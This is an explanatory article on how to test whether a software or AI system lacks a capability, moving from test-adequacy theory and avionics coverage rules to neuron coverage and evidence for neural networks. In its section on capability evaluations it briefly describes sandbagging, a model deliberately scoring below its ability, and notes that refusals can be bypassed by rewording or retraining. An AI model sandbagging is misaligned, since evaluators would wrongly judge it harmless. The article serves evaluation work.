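# How to test whether an AI system lacks a capability

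## What it means to test for something a system cannot do

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with what the program should produce. Testers usually want to know whether the program does its job, but sometimes they want assurance that a system cannot do something. Developers of large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots, trained on very large amounts of text) claim, for example, that a model cannot carry out a cyberattack on its own or cannot give a beginner real help in making a biological weapon. Such claims help developers decide which safeguards a model needs before release. A *negative capability claim* is a claim that a system cannot do a specified task at a specified success rate, given specified users and resources.

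The claim that an AI system cannot do something covers every case, including those nobody has tried, but each test covers only one. Software engineers faced the same problem long before language models existed, because the claim that a program has no faults also covers untried cases. They developed a theory of *test adequacy*, which addresses when a set of tests is thorough enough, and much of it applies to AI systems too.

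### Dijkstra's remark and the theorem against it

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the best-known statement about the limits of testing, that it serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". The remark appears in his *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), though writers usually date it to 1972. He drew it from an argument about a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers, part of a computer his university had bought. The circuit accepts 2^54 pairs of numbers, about 18 million billion. One multiplication took some tens of microseconds, so trying every pair would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform almost none of these multiplications in its working life, but nobody knew in advance which ones it would perform, so every one had to be right. A tester who sampled a feasible number of pairs could miss whole classes of critical cases.

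The argument holds only if there are too many inputs to try and the tester treats the circuit as a black box, looking only at its inputs and outputs. A circuit that adds two 4-bit numbers has only 256 possible inputs, so a tester can show that it contains no fault by trying them all, provided that it behaves the same way each time. For larger circuits, Dijkstra recommended reasoning from their internal structure. In *Structured programming* he argued that software also has far too many inputs to sample, so a proof of correctness has to come from the program text.

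A formal reply came from Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*. They proved that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors. Bougé (1985), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing*, restates their definitions in a compact form. Let D be the set of all inputs to a program, and let OK(d) mean that the program handles input d correctly. A test set T is a subset of D, and it is successful if OK(t) holds for every t in T. A criterion C is a condition that a test set either satisfies or does not, such as "the tests together execute every statement of the program". Goodenough and Gerhart define two properties of criteria:

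- C is *reliable* if all test sets that satisfy it agree, so that either all of them succeed or all of them fail.
- C is *valid* if, for every input that the program mishandles, some test set that satisfies C fails.

The theorem is that if C is reliable and valid, and a single test set that satisfies C succeeds, then the program is correct on every input in D. To prove this, suppose the program mishandles some input in D. Because C is valid, at least one test set that satisfies C fails. Because C is reliable, they all fail, including the one the tester ran. But that test set succeeded, so the program is correct on every input in D.

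The proof is sound, but to use it somebody must first establish that the criterion is reliable and valid for the program at hand. Bougé therefore describes testing as a special case of proving, in which a computer can run the tests and a person must supply the rest by reasoning. Goodenough and Gerhart accepted that the practical value of their theorem depended on being able to show when a test is reliable. They also gave examples in which testing every statement, every branching condition or even every path through a program is not enough.

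Howden (1976), in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy*, used "reliable" in a stronger sense, for a test set that reveals an error whenever the program contains one. He proved that no testing strategy a computer could carry out is reliable for all programs. Such a strategy would produce, for any program, a finite set of tests guaranteed to expose any error. Running those tests would then settle whether the program is correct, which no algorithm can do for every program.

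Weyuker and Ostrand (1980) re-examined the definitions of reliability and validity in *Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains*. Zhu, Hall and May (1997), in their survey *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, credit them with finding that, for any given program, every criterion is either reliable or valid. For example, if a program goes wrong only on the input 7, the criterion "test the input 0 and nothing else" is not valid, because no test set that satisfies it will ever fail. But since all such test sets pass, they agree with each other, which makes the criterion reliable and shows that reliability alone is not a sign of a good test.

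Reliability and validity are also relative to a particular program. Fixing a fault creates a new program, and a criterion that was reliable and valid for the old version may be neither for the new one. Requiring a criterion to be reliable and valid for all programs does not help, because only exhaustive testing meets that requirement.

### Assumptions under which tests do show absence

Testing can still give some guarantees if the tester assumes something about how the system could be wrong. Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, found a strategy that is both valid and reliable for one class of designs. A finite-state machine has a fixed list of states, and its next action and next state depend only on its present state and the input. The tester first estimates the largest number of states the correct design could have, then builds input sequences that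 take the machine through every transition, and extends each with inputs chosen to tell any state from any other. If the estimate was high enough, a design that responds correctly to all of these sequences has no error in its control structure. Chow showed that the method catches transitions to a wrong state that a test of every branch can miss.

The estimate comes from human judgment, and a more cautious estimate requires much more testing. Each extra state the tester allows for makes the longest sequences one input longer and multiplies their number by roughly the number of different inputs.

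*Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification*, a 1976 technical report from Virginia Polytechnic Institute, instead assumes that the program under test and the correct program both belong to a known finite set of programs. A finite number of test points is then enough to establish that the two are equivalent. The expected number of points is at most the logarithm of the size of the set, so squaring the number of candidate programs only doubles the bound.

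Weyuker and Ostrand's revealing subdomains belong to the same family. As Bougé explains the idea, the tester divides the inputs into regions where the program gets either everything right or everything wrong, so one test per region is enough. He calls the belief that a region has this property a uniformity hypothesis, and classes it as a postulate about the program. Running more tests inside a region can refute the hypothesis, but only testing every input in the region can confirm it.

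### Deciding when to stop testing

After these results, researchers largely gave up looking for ideal criteria and turned to usable approximations. Zhu and colleagues give the definition that the field settled on. A *test adequacy criterion* is a function C with three arguments: a program p, a specification s (the description of what the program should do) and a test set t. It comes in two versions:

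- As a stopping rule, C(p, s, t) is either true or false. If it is true, the tester may stop.
- As a measure, C(p, s, t) is a number between 0 and 1, and a higher number means more thorough testing.

A measure becomes a stopping rule once the tester picks a level at which to stop, such as 0.8. The criterion also determines what the tester must record. Counting executed statements requires a log of which statements ran, while other criteria need only the outputs.

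The definition leaves out whether the program passed the tests. Weyuker (1986), in *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy*, argues that it should, because adequacy concerns how well the program was tested. A correct program may have had poor tests, and a program with adequate tests may still be faulty. She supports the argument with a theorem. Adding tests should never make an adequate test set inadequate. Suppose a criterion has this property and also requires the program to pass every test in the set. Then no faulty program can have an adequate test set, because adding an input on which it fails would make the set inadequate. Zhu and colleagues concede that the exact relationship between any particular criterion and the correctness of the software "remains unclear".

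Several of Weyuker's other observations are relevant to claims that a system cannot do something. She quotes the testing specialist Glenford Myers, who said the two most common rules in industry were to stop testing when the schedule runs out and to stop when all the tests run without finding an error. Myers thought both were counterproductive. The second rule favours weak tests, because they are more likely to run without finding an error.

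Weyuker also considers a text formatter that its makers intend for secretaries writing letters. She argues that the tester should not go lightly over features that secretaries are not expected to use, because people find uses for programs that they were "never going to use", and a later user has a right to expect that every part was adequately tested. If the tests covered only certain intended uses, she wants that restriction written into the specification.

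Some branches of a program may be impossible to reach on any input, and no general method can identify them all. The percentage of branches exercised describes only what the tests covered. A tester who has exercised 80 percent of the branches therefore cannot tell from that figure alone whether any input could reach the remaining 20 percent.

### Three kinds of criteria on one small program

The survey by Zhu and colleagues sorts criteria partly by approach and partly by the information on which they draw. Structural criteria concern the parts of a program that the tests exercise. Fault-based criteria concern the tests' power to detect faults. Specification-based criteria start from the description of what the program should do and ignore its internals. A three-line program that returns the smaller of two numbers is enough to show how they differ:

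```
result = a
if b <= a: result = b
return result
```

Suppose a programmer mistakenly writes `result = b` in the first line, which gives essentially the faulty program in the teaching notes *Subdomain Criteria*. With a = 5 and b = 3, the condition in the second line holds, every statement executes, and the program correctly returns 3. *Coverage* is the share of some set of items that the tests exercise, so this test achieves 100 percent statement coverage without revealing the fault. Branch coverage also requires a test in which the condition is false, such as a = 3 and b = 5, for which the faulty program returns 5 instead of 3.

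Fault-based testing deliberately uses such slips. A *mutant* is a copy of the program with a known fault planted in it. The tests kill a mutant if its output differs from the original's on at least one of them. Suppose the correct program has four mutants. The first has `result = b` as its first line, the second reverses the comparison (`b >= a`), and the third assigns `a` instead of `b` in the second line. The fourth has `<` in place of `<=`, which never changes the output, because the two comparisons differ only when the numbers are equal, and then either number gives the same result. Testers leave such equivalent mutants out of the count. The *mutation score* is the share of the remaining mutants that the tests kill. The single test (5, 3) kills two of the three but not the first, whose fault statement coverage also missed. Mutation testing depends on assumptions about how closely planted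 faults resemble real ones.

A tester working from the specification would choose test cases without looking at the code. Given the specification "Return the smaller of two numbers", the tester would check three cases: the first number is smaller, the second is smaller, or they are equal.

| Tests (a, b) | Statements executed | Branches taken | Mutants killed | Specified cases tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
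| (5, 3) | all | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| (5, 3), (3, 5) | all | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| (5, 3), (3, 5), (4, 4) | all | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The three tests together score 100 percent on every measure. If somebody added a line that made the program return 0 whenever a equals 7919, the three tests from the specification would still pass. The specification does not mention 7919, so a tester working from it has no reason to try that number. Statement coverage, however, would fall below 100 percent and show that the extra line had not run. Structural criteria are especially useful for checking a claim that a program does *not* do something, because they can draw attention to behaviour that nobody asked for, but only where that behaviour has a recognisable place in the code.

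Testers can also ignore both the code and the specification and draw inputs at random. Zhu and colleagues call such tests representative if the inputs appear in the same proportions as in real use. Representative tests give an estimate of how often the program will fail in ordinary use, but they would almost never include 7919. Someone who knew about the extra line, or was looking for something like it, would make the program fail far more often than estimated.

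### The logical form of a negative capability claim

To claim that a program has a bug is to claim that some input exists on which it goes wrong, and one such input proves the point. To claim that it has no bugs is to make a statement about all inputs. Claims about AI capabilities divide in the same way, with more to specify. Let E be the set of all methods of using a system that are open to a stated actor. A single method e in E consists of the prompts, the tools, the computing budget and any further training that the actor gives the model. The negative claim then reads:

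*For every method e in E, the probability that the system completes the task under e is below a stated rate r.*

The positive claim is that at least one method in E succeeds with probability r or more. One recorded success is enough to prove that the system can do the task at all, and showing that it succeeds at a given rate takes repeated runs of only one method. Someone who makes the negative claim has to rule out every method in E, including methods that nobody has thought of yet.

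Goodenough and Gerhart's definitions apply here if we replace inputs with methods and OK with "the system fails at the task". A successful test is then what evaluators call a *null result*, an evaluation in which the capability did not appear. A criterion is valid if, whenever some method open to the actor works, at least one evaluation meeting the criterion would find a working method. A criterion is reliable if all teams that meet it would reach the same verdict. In practice, two teams may follow the same written protocol and still reach different verdicts because one is better at writing prompts.

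Evaluators who report a null result are uncertain for two reasons. The first is that a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so a method that fails today may succeed tomorrow. Evaluators can repeat the method and use statistics to turn a run of failures into an upper bound on its success rate. The second is that a method they didn't try might succeed. Repeating the methods they did try can't rule this out, and they can't generalize statistically to the rest of E because they didn't choose their methods at random from E, and nobody has a list of E that would let them do so.

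A claim that leaves the actor, the resources or the rate unstated is hard to test and easy to misread. Suppose a model completes a task in 2 percent of attempts. It will almost always fail for a person who makes one attempt. A person who can make 100 independent attempts and recognise a success has about an 87 percent chance of getting at least one (1 minus 0.98 to the power of 100). "The model cannot do this" may be a fair summary for the first person, but it is false for the second.

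If experts with large budgets and permission to retrain a model cannot get it to do something, neither can beginners who have only some of the same means. Evaluators who are worried about a weaker actor can therefore test with the means of a stronger one. This works only if the stronger actor has everything the weaker one has, including time and persistence. A two-week evaluation by specialists does not necessarily cover everything that thousands of members of the public will try in a year.

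### Capability, tendency and refusal

A *capability* is something a system can do when someone tries to get it to, while a *tendency* is something it does unprompted. To study a tendency, evaluators sample ordinary situations and count how often the behaviour occurs, much as in representative testing of a program. To study a capability, they have to try hard to produce the behaviour. Its absence from ordinary conversations is poor evidence that the system lacks the capability, since ordinary users were not trying to produce it.

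A refusal is evidence of a model's tendencies. Developers train many models to decline dangerous requests, but a model that declines a request may answer a different wording of it, or may answer after further training by someone who has a copy of the model. If evaluators ask for the steps of a dangerous procedure and receive only refusals, they have learned something about the safeguard but almost nothing about whether the model is capable of producing the steps.

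A low score can have causes other than refusal. A model that solves none of 50 hacking exercises may lack the skill, but it may also have had no way to run code, too few attempts, or a scoring program that rejected correct answers. It may also be *sandbagging*, which means performing below its ability on a test, either strategically or because somebody trained it to. The score is zero in every case, but only a lack of skill would support a negative capability claim.

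*Elicitation* is the effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompting, tools, more computing power or further training. Too little elicitation leads to *under-elicitation*, a score below what the model could reach. Evaluators can always write another prompt or build another tool, so they need a stopping rule, or adequacy criterion. One candidate is to stop once the effort matches what the stated actor could put in. Another is to stop when more effort no longer raises the score. Such a plateau is easy to see on a graph, but it shows only that the methods tried so far have stopped raising the score, and a different method may still raise it.

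Evaluators can at least check whether their test can give a positive result by running it on a *positive control*, a system known to have the property in question. Mutants serve the same purpose for a program's test set. If a model known to hack well also scores zero on the 50 hacking exercises, the new model's zero is no evidence that it cannot hack.

### What makes a system open-ended

Dijkstra's multiplier had too many possible inputs to test exhaustively, but it was otherwise an easy case. Every pair of numbers had one correct product, the inputs were finite and all of one kind, and the engineers had designed it only to multiply. Language models have none of these advantages, and neither do *agents*, which developers build by giving language models tools and letting them act over many steps. These systems are open-ended, meaning that they have no complete specification, no practical bound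 on their inputs, and abilities that nobody designed.

No document lists the right response to every prompt. Weyuker allows for incomplete specifications by treating the inputs they leave out as "don't care" cases, and she sees little point in testing a program where any output would be acceptable. For a language model, the specification leaves out an enormous number of inputs, and an unwanted capability would appear among those. Evaluators can write a partial specification that lists forbidden outcomes instead of correct answers. Engineers have long treated computer security this way, requiring that no attack succeed. With such a list, an evaluator can recognize a successful attack but still doesn't know which inputs might cause one.

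A language model has too many possible inputs to test them all. It reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 different prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens, compared with fewer than 10^17 pairs for the multiplier. Many models accept much longer prompts, and an agent also reads web pages, files and the output of its own tools. Testers would need fewer tests if the inputs fell into uniform regions, but this uniformity hypothesis is hard to defend when rewording a question or adding an instruction to work step by step can change a wrong answer into a right one.

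Developers choose a model's data, architecture and training procedure rather than writing its abilities one at a time. The abilities emerge from training, including some that the developers did not intend and may discover only after release. An unplanned skill in a neural network has no line of its own to find, unlike the extra line in the 7919 program, because all of the model's skills share the same billions of weights. This largely rules out the alternative that Dijkstra recommended. Anyone with access to the weights can read every number, but no known method turns those numbers into a full list of what the model can do. Chow's tester could at least put an upper limit on the number of states, and the Virginia Polytechnic theorem starts from a finite set of candidate programs. To claim that a language model cannot do something, an evaluator has to find some other assumption and defend it.

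## Coverage in aircraft software and in neural networks

Aviation regulators expect evidence that an aircraft's software does not do things nobody asked for. Developers usually provide it by following DO-178C, a set of guidelines for airborne software that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts. A safety assessment assigns each piece of software a level based on how serious its failure could be. Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, has the strictest rules.

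### How DO-178C looks for unintended functions

Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, explain the method as it stood in DO-178B, the previous version. DO-178C keeps the same approach, which has four steps:

1. Engineers write down what the software must do, as a list of requirements.
2. Testers write tests from the requirements, for abnormal as well as normal conditions, and check that every requirement has tests.
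3. They run the tests and record which parts of the code execute.
4. They account for any code that did not execute.

A function without a requirement has no test, so the first two steps cannot reveal it. Measuring coverage can reveal the function if it has its own code that the tests did not reach.

NASA's *SWE-189*, a page in the agency's software engineering handbook, gives four possible reasons why code did not run:

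- The code does something essential, but nobody wrote the requirement for it.
- The requirement exists, but nobody wrote a test for it.
- The code is "dead", meaning that it serves no requirement and the software does not need it.
- The code is "deactivated", meaning that it is meant to run only in other configurations of the product.

The right response depends on the reason. Engineers can add a missing requirement or test. LDRA, which sells testing tools, says that dead code should be removed under DO-178C. NASA sometimes allows dead or deactivated code to stay untested in its own projects, but suggests that managers make sure it cannot run by accident.

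Testers are not allowed to close a coverage gap by writing a test from the code. The previous section described a program that should return the smaller of two numbers, with an extra line that makes it return 0 whenever a equals 7919. A tester who noticed that the line had not run could read it, set a to 7919 and record 0 as the expected result. The test would pass, coverage would reach 100 percent, and the extra line would look legitimate. A tester working from the requirement would expect the smaller number, so the same input would expose the fault. This is why Hayhurst and colleagues stress that "exercised" code means code whose behaviour somebody has compared with a requirement.

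They also show how a programmer's harmless-looking choice can add behaviour. Suppose the software must report when a stop light is red. One programmer checks whether the red lamp is on, and another checks that the green and yellow lamps are both off. The two versions agree as long as exactly one lamp is lit, but if the light loses power, the second version reports red. The tester may not know which version the programmer chose and, without measuring code coverage, may never test a case where the two differ.

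### Modified condition/decision coverage on one decision

The coverage that DO-178C requires depends on the software level. Levels A to C require tests that execute every statement. Levels A and B also require every decision, such as the test in an "if" statement, to come out both true and false. Only level A requires *modified condition/decision coverage*, or MC/DC. A condition is one of the simple true-or-false parts of a decision. MC/DC requires tests to show that each condition can change the outcome of its decision on its own.

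Take the decision "A and (B or C)". It has three conditions and therefore eight possible combinations of inputs, but four tests are enough:

| Test | A | B | C | A and (B or C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | true |
| 2 | false | true | false | false |
| 3 | true | false | false | false |
| 4 | true | false | true | true |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so A affects the outcome on its own. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. In general, a decision with n inputs needs at least n + 1 tests, while testing every combination takes 2^n.

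MC/DC saves many tests when a decision has many conditions. Hayhurst and colleagues report about 20,000 decisions in five level A avionics units. Most had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. With 36 inputs, MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests, while trying every combination would take about 69 billion, or almost 22 years at 100 tests per second.

The four tests in the table catch many mistakes. If the programmer leaves out C and writes "A and B", the code fails test 4. If the programmer leaves out A, it fails test 2. But the tests miss the mistake if the programmer writes "A and (B xor C)", where "xor" means that exactly one of the two is true. This version goes wrong only when all three conditions are true, and none of the four tests covers that combination. The faulty code passes every test, and the tests also satisfy MC/DC for it.

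Measuring coverage can also expose faults that the test results miss. In one of the tutorial's examples, the requirement is "A and (B xor C)" but the programmer mistakenly writes "B and (B xor C)". Four tests written from the requirement all give the expected results. These tests would satisfy MC/DC for the correct code but don't for the faulty code, so an engineer has to go back to the requirement and write another test. When A is true, B is false and C is true, the result should be true, but the code returns false.

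Even full MC/DC leaves some unintended behaviour undetected. A line that divides by a − 7919 runs in every test and fails only when a equals 7919, so the coverage record shows nothing unusual. The compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, may also introduce problems. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate by the testing specialist Boris Beizer that tests covering every source statement might cover 75 percent or less of the machine-level ones. Level A software therefore needs additional checks if the compiler produces instructions that engineers cannot trace to the source.

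### Intent, correctness and innocuity

DO-178C sets out activities that suit conventional code. In December 2015 the FAA sponsored a workshop to look for more general properties that would justify approving any product for use on an aircraft. The group that grew out of it settled on three, known as the *Overarching Properties*. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, defines them roughly as follows:

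- *Intent*: the written record of what the product should do is a correct and complete account of what its stakeholders want.
- *Correctness*: the product does what the record says, under all foreseeable operating conditions.
- *Innocuity*: any part of the product that the record does not require has no unacceptable impact, meaning no impact that compromises the safety assessment.

Intent and correctness can cover prohibitions if somebody thought of them. For example, if the stakeholders say that the aircraft must never steer off the runway, that constraint is recorded and engineers can test for it. Innocuity is the property closest to a negative capability claim, because it covers every extra part of the product that nobody wrote down, whether or not anyone knows the part is there.

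Innocuity allows a product to have extra parts and do things nobody asked for, as long as these are harmless. Holloway gives two reasons for this. Engineers often reuse an existing component when they need only some of its functions. Design decisions also create requirements that nobody could have derived from the original ones, and innocuity gives additional assurance that these cause no safety problems. Holloway adds that the group assumes the three properties are sufficient for approval but has not yet demonstrated this conclusively.

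In conventional software, much of the evidence for innocuity comes from coverage. Engineers can treat any code that the requirements-based tests did not reach as suspect and examine each part of it. This works only if unwanted behaviour comes from code separate from the code that produces the required behaviour.

### Neuron coverage

A neural network is built from layers of *neurons*, small units that add up weighted inputs and pass on a result. Training sets the weights. The program that runs the network is mostly a loop of multiplications and additions, and nearly all of it executes on any input. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that for most of the systems it tested, a single randomly picked input gave 100 percent code coverage.

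Code coverage fails for neural networks because no specific line of code corresponds to an unplanned behaviour. *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns* (2022), a conference talk on airborne software, notes that an unfamiliar input may produce activations that never occurred in training, and therefore an unexpected output. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a presentation from the avionics company Collins Aerospace, Cofer (2023) says that individual neurons and weights do not represent design choices, so engineers cannot trace them to requirements.

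Pei and colleagues proposed measuring neurons instead of lines of code. A neuron counts as activated if its output exceeds a chosen threshold. For a test set T, *neuron coverage* is

*the number of neurons that at least one input in T activates, divided by the total number of neurons.*

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) likens this to statement coverage, with neurons in place of statements.

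A tiny network shows how the measure works. Suppose training on pairs of positive numbers has produced a network that returns the smaller of a and b, using two neurons between its inputs and its output:

```
h1 = max(0, a)
h2 = max(0, a - b)
output = h1 - h2
```

With a threshold of 0, three tests give these results:

| Test (a, b) | h1 | h2 | Output | Correct answer | Neuron coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
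| (3, 5) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| (5, 3) | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| (−4, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 | 100% |

The first two tests achieve full coverage, and the network answers both correctly, but it gives a wrong answer whenever a is negative. No neuron is responsible for the fault, and the test that exposes it activates no neurons, so a tester trying to raise coverage would have had no reason to include that test. The score also depends on the threshold. If a neuron's output had to exceed 2 to count as activated, the first two tests would cover only half of the neurons.

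Neuron coverage can help if unwanted behaviour has its own neuron. Suppose the network had a third neuron that activated only when a was above 7918 and then corrupted the answer. Ordinary tests would leave that neuron inactive, so coverage would stop at two thirds. In real networks, however, a behaviour usually depends on many neurons, which often contribute to many other behaviours too.

Pei and colleagues give an example in which the combination of active neurons matters. A network that sorts pictures into faces and cars might have one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to red things, and it might mistake a clown with a red nose for a car. Testing it on one picture of an ordinary face and one of a red car would activate both neurons without revealing the mistake, although Pei and colleagues use the example to argue for better coverage.

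Individual neurons are too easy to cover, but testers can't cover every combination of active and inactive neurons, because a layer of only 100 neurons has about 10^30 combinations.

### Whether higher neuron coverage finds more defects

DeepXplore was a testing tool as well as a measure. It took several networks that did the same job and altered an input step by step, looking for changes that made the networks disagree and activated new neurons. If one self-driving network steered left and the others steered right, at least one of them was probably wrong. The method found thousands of errors in 15 networks with 132,057 neurons in total. For example, one driving network correctly turned left in one image but turned right into a guardrail in a darker version of the same image. On average, the tool's inputs reached 34.4 percent higher neuron coverage than the same number of random inputs.

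These results do not show that coverage found the errors, because the tool also searched directly for disagreement. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the search for errors more likely explains why such methods succeed. It also reports that adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a network) occur throughout the space that these criteria divide up, while natural inputs are very sparse there.

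High neuron coverage also turned out to be easy to achieve. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100 percent coverage, and reports that networks still behaved incorrectly on unusual inputs after coverage was complete. By contrast, Pei and colleagues had found that one random input typically covered less than 10 percent. Differences in thresholds and networks may explain part of the gap, which is a reason not to compare scores between studies.

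Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested the assumption directly in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They took two well-known algorithms that alter inputs until a network makes a mistake, and added a term to each that rewarded diverse activations, so that the resulting tests would cover more neurons. They then compared the test sets on how many defects they found, how natural the inputs looked, and how evenly the network's outputs were spread across the possible classes.

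In most of the experimental configurations, higher coverage made the tests find fewer defects, look less natural and push the network towards particular classes. Harel-Canada and colleagues concluded that raising neuron coverage may not be a meaningful goal when generating tests. If so, finding no failures with high-coverage tests may be weaker evidence of safety than finding none with lower-coverage tests.

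Other studies had similar findings. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that improving coverage did not make networks more robust. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) re-examined work by Yan and colleagues, who had found a coverage-driven method less effective than a competing one. Researchers continue to propose and dispute new criteria. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) surveys the field, and *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) critically reviews a layer-by-layer criterion that accounts for the distribution of activations.

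Most of the early evidence concerns networks far smaller than today's language models, and neuron coverage will probably work even less well on the larger ones. A language model processes text one token at a time, and each token gives every neuron another chance to activate. Suppose a neuron activates on one token in 100, independently each time. A single prompt of 1,000 tokens would then activate it at least once with a probability above 99.99 percent. A few long prompts on harmless subjects could therefore cover almost every such neuron. More refined criteria do not always carry over to language models. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* notes that one of them assumes a fully connected feedforward network and does not extend to attention networks, which include most language models.

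### Surprise adequacy

*Surprise adequacy*, another response to the failure of neuron coverage, measures how much a new input differs from the training data by comparing the activations they produce. In a simple version, the tester treats the neurons' outputs as coordinates and measures the distance from the new input's point to the nearest training point. A larger distance means a more surprising input. To turn this into a coverage measure, the tester divides the range of distances into intervals and counts how many the tests reach.

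To apply the measure to the tiny network above, suppose its training data contained every pair of whole numbers from 1 to 10. The input (−4, 2) gives the activations (0, 0), and the nearest activations from the training data are (1, 0), so its distance is 1. Any pair from the training data has a distance of 0. The measure therefore identifies (−4, 2) as unfamiliar, which neuron coverage did not.

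However, the network can still get unfamiliar inputs right. The input (7919, 8000) gives the activations (7919, 0), which are 7909 away from the nearest training point, yet the network correctly returns 7919. This input is thousands of times more surprising than the one the network got wrong. A tester can use surprise to choose which inputs to check first, but still needs some way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

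Surprise adequacy is also likely to miss behaviour that the network learned in training. If a language model learned a dangerous procedure from its training documents, a question about that procedure may produce activations similar to those produced by the training data. The measure is better suited to finding situations that training did not prepare the network for than to finding skills it learned.

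### Evidence proposed by NASA

Engineers who want to put neural networks on aircraft have looked for evidence that does not depend on code coverage. The NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) lists many kinds. It concentrates on feedforward networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change after training. Much of the evidence relies on an *operational design domain*, a description of the conditions under which the network should work, such as ranges of speed, weather and light.

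The kinds of evidence differ in what they can detect. The table applies five of them to the tiny network, which goes wrong when a is negative:

| Evidence | What engineers do | Would it reveal the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the operational design domain | Check that the data span the full range of each condition of use | Yes, if the stated range includes negative numbers and the tests sample them |
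| Local robustness | Show that small changes to an input do not change the answer beyond a set tolerance | No. Near (−4, 2) the network steadily returns 0, which is stable but wrong |
| Neuron-pattern rules | Find and prove rules of the form "if these neurons activate, the output has this property" | Only indirectly. The rule "if h1 activates, the answer is right" is true but does not cover negative values of a |
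| Adaptive stress testing | Use machine learning to search a simulation for conditions that cause failure | Probably, if the search can try negative numbers |
| Runtime monitoring | Check each answer against a rule while the system is in use | Yes, if the rule is that the answer must never exceed either input |

Three of these methods can prove something or stop a failure, but each has a narrow scope. A robustness proof covers every input in a small region, tested or not, but the network may behave wrongly throughout that region. A proven neuron-pattern rule covers every input that fits the pattern, but no others. A monitor can stop a bad answer even if nobody foresaw its cause, but somebody must have defined bad answers in advance.

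Stress testing can find failures but cannot prove that there are none, so a search that finds no failure has the same limits as any other null result. Agogino and colleagues value the method partly because it does not rely on the developers' ideas about where the network is weak.

Their report also adapts requirements coverage to training data. Engineers write a requirement in formal logic, and a tool lists the ways the network could satisfy it. The data are complete if they contain at least one example of each. This check can reveal that a required behaviour has no examples, but it cannot reveal behaviour that no requirement mentions, as code coverage did for conventional software.

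Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, argues that the shortage of precise requirements is the main obstacle to testing, mathematical proof and runtime monitoring. Engineers can write down and check the rules for a collision avoidance system, but a network that recognises birds has only its example pictures, and nobody can state exactly what makes something a hummingbird. He considers activating every neuron in a network easy but "not very meaningful".

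A proof can succeed where sampling might not if the network is small and the requirement is precise. Cofer describes an analysis of a collision avoidance network with Marabou, a tool that checks whether a property holds for every input in a stated range. The analysis confirmed that the aircraft always turned away from another aircraft flying in the same direction when the two were dangerously close, less than 2,750 metres apart. It also found that, at the minimum distance, the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming one, which was unintended.

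Cofer would limit the use of neural networks according to what engineers can show about them. Where failure would have only minor consequences, engineers could treat the network as a black box and present no evidence about unintended functions. For more critical uses, Cofer would allow only simple networks that take a few well-defined sensor readings. Networks that interpret images are still too complex to meet the same objectives.

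Agogino and colleagues list things that a test adequacy criterion could measure, but they do not set a stopping rule for how much evidence is enough at a given level of risk.

### An innocuity argument for a runway system

Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) build a safety argument for a whole system in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*. The FAA sponsored the report, though it does not represent FAA policy. The system is hypothetical and keeps an aircraft on the centre line of the runway after touchdown. Neural networks estimate the aircraft's sideways position and heading from camera images, and a flight management computer uses these estimates to steer. Because a failure could be catastrophic, the report assigns the system to level A.

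The example network was trained on 179,327 simulated images from mornings, afternoons, nights and overcast days. Its average squared error was between 2.7 and 3.7 in the three daytime conditions, but 15.7 at night. A version trained only on morning images had an error of 2.3 in the morning and 103.4 at night. Engineers can find such weaknesses by comparing the test conditions with the intended conditions of use, but not by reading the code, which would look the same for both networks.

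Paul and colleagues explain that innocuity is hard to show because engineers cannot always identify the "parts" of a neural network and trace them to requirements. They therefore begin with the possible harm. Their argument has three steps:

1. Engineers identify every failure condition of the network component, meaning any behaviour that could contribute to an unacceptable impact.
2. For each one, they write a requirement that prevents or contains it, either for the component itself or for the equipment that receives its output.
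3. They conclude that no part of the component can have an unacceptable impact, whatever the individual neurons do.

The first step includes ordinary mistakes, in which a network that meets all its requirements still gives a wrong answer on a normal image it has never seen. The component cannot detect such a mistake, so the designers use three cameras, each with its own network. If the three results disagree for 10 consecutive cycles, the flight management computer must announce a failure. An input filter is also meant to keep out images unlike the training images.

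These safeguards can detect a clearly abnormal image or an error that affects only one camera's result, but they can miss an error that all three networks share. If the three units run the same network, or networks trained on the same data, they may all misjudge an unusual runway marking in the same way. Their results would then agree, so the computer would not report a failure. DeepXplore can also miss shared errors, because it too relies on disagreement between networks.

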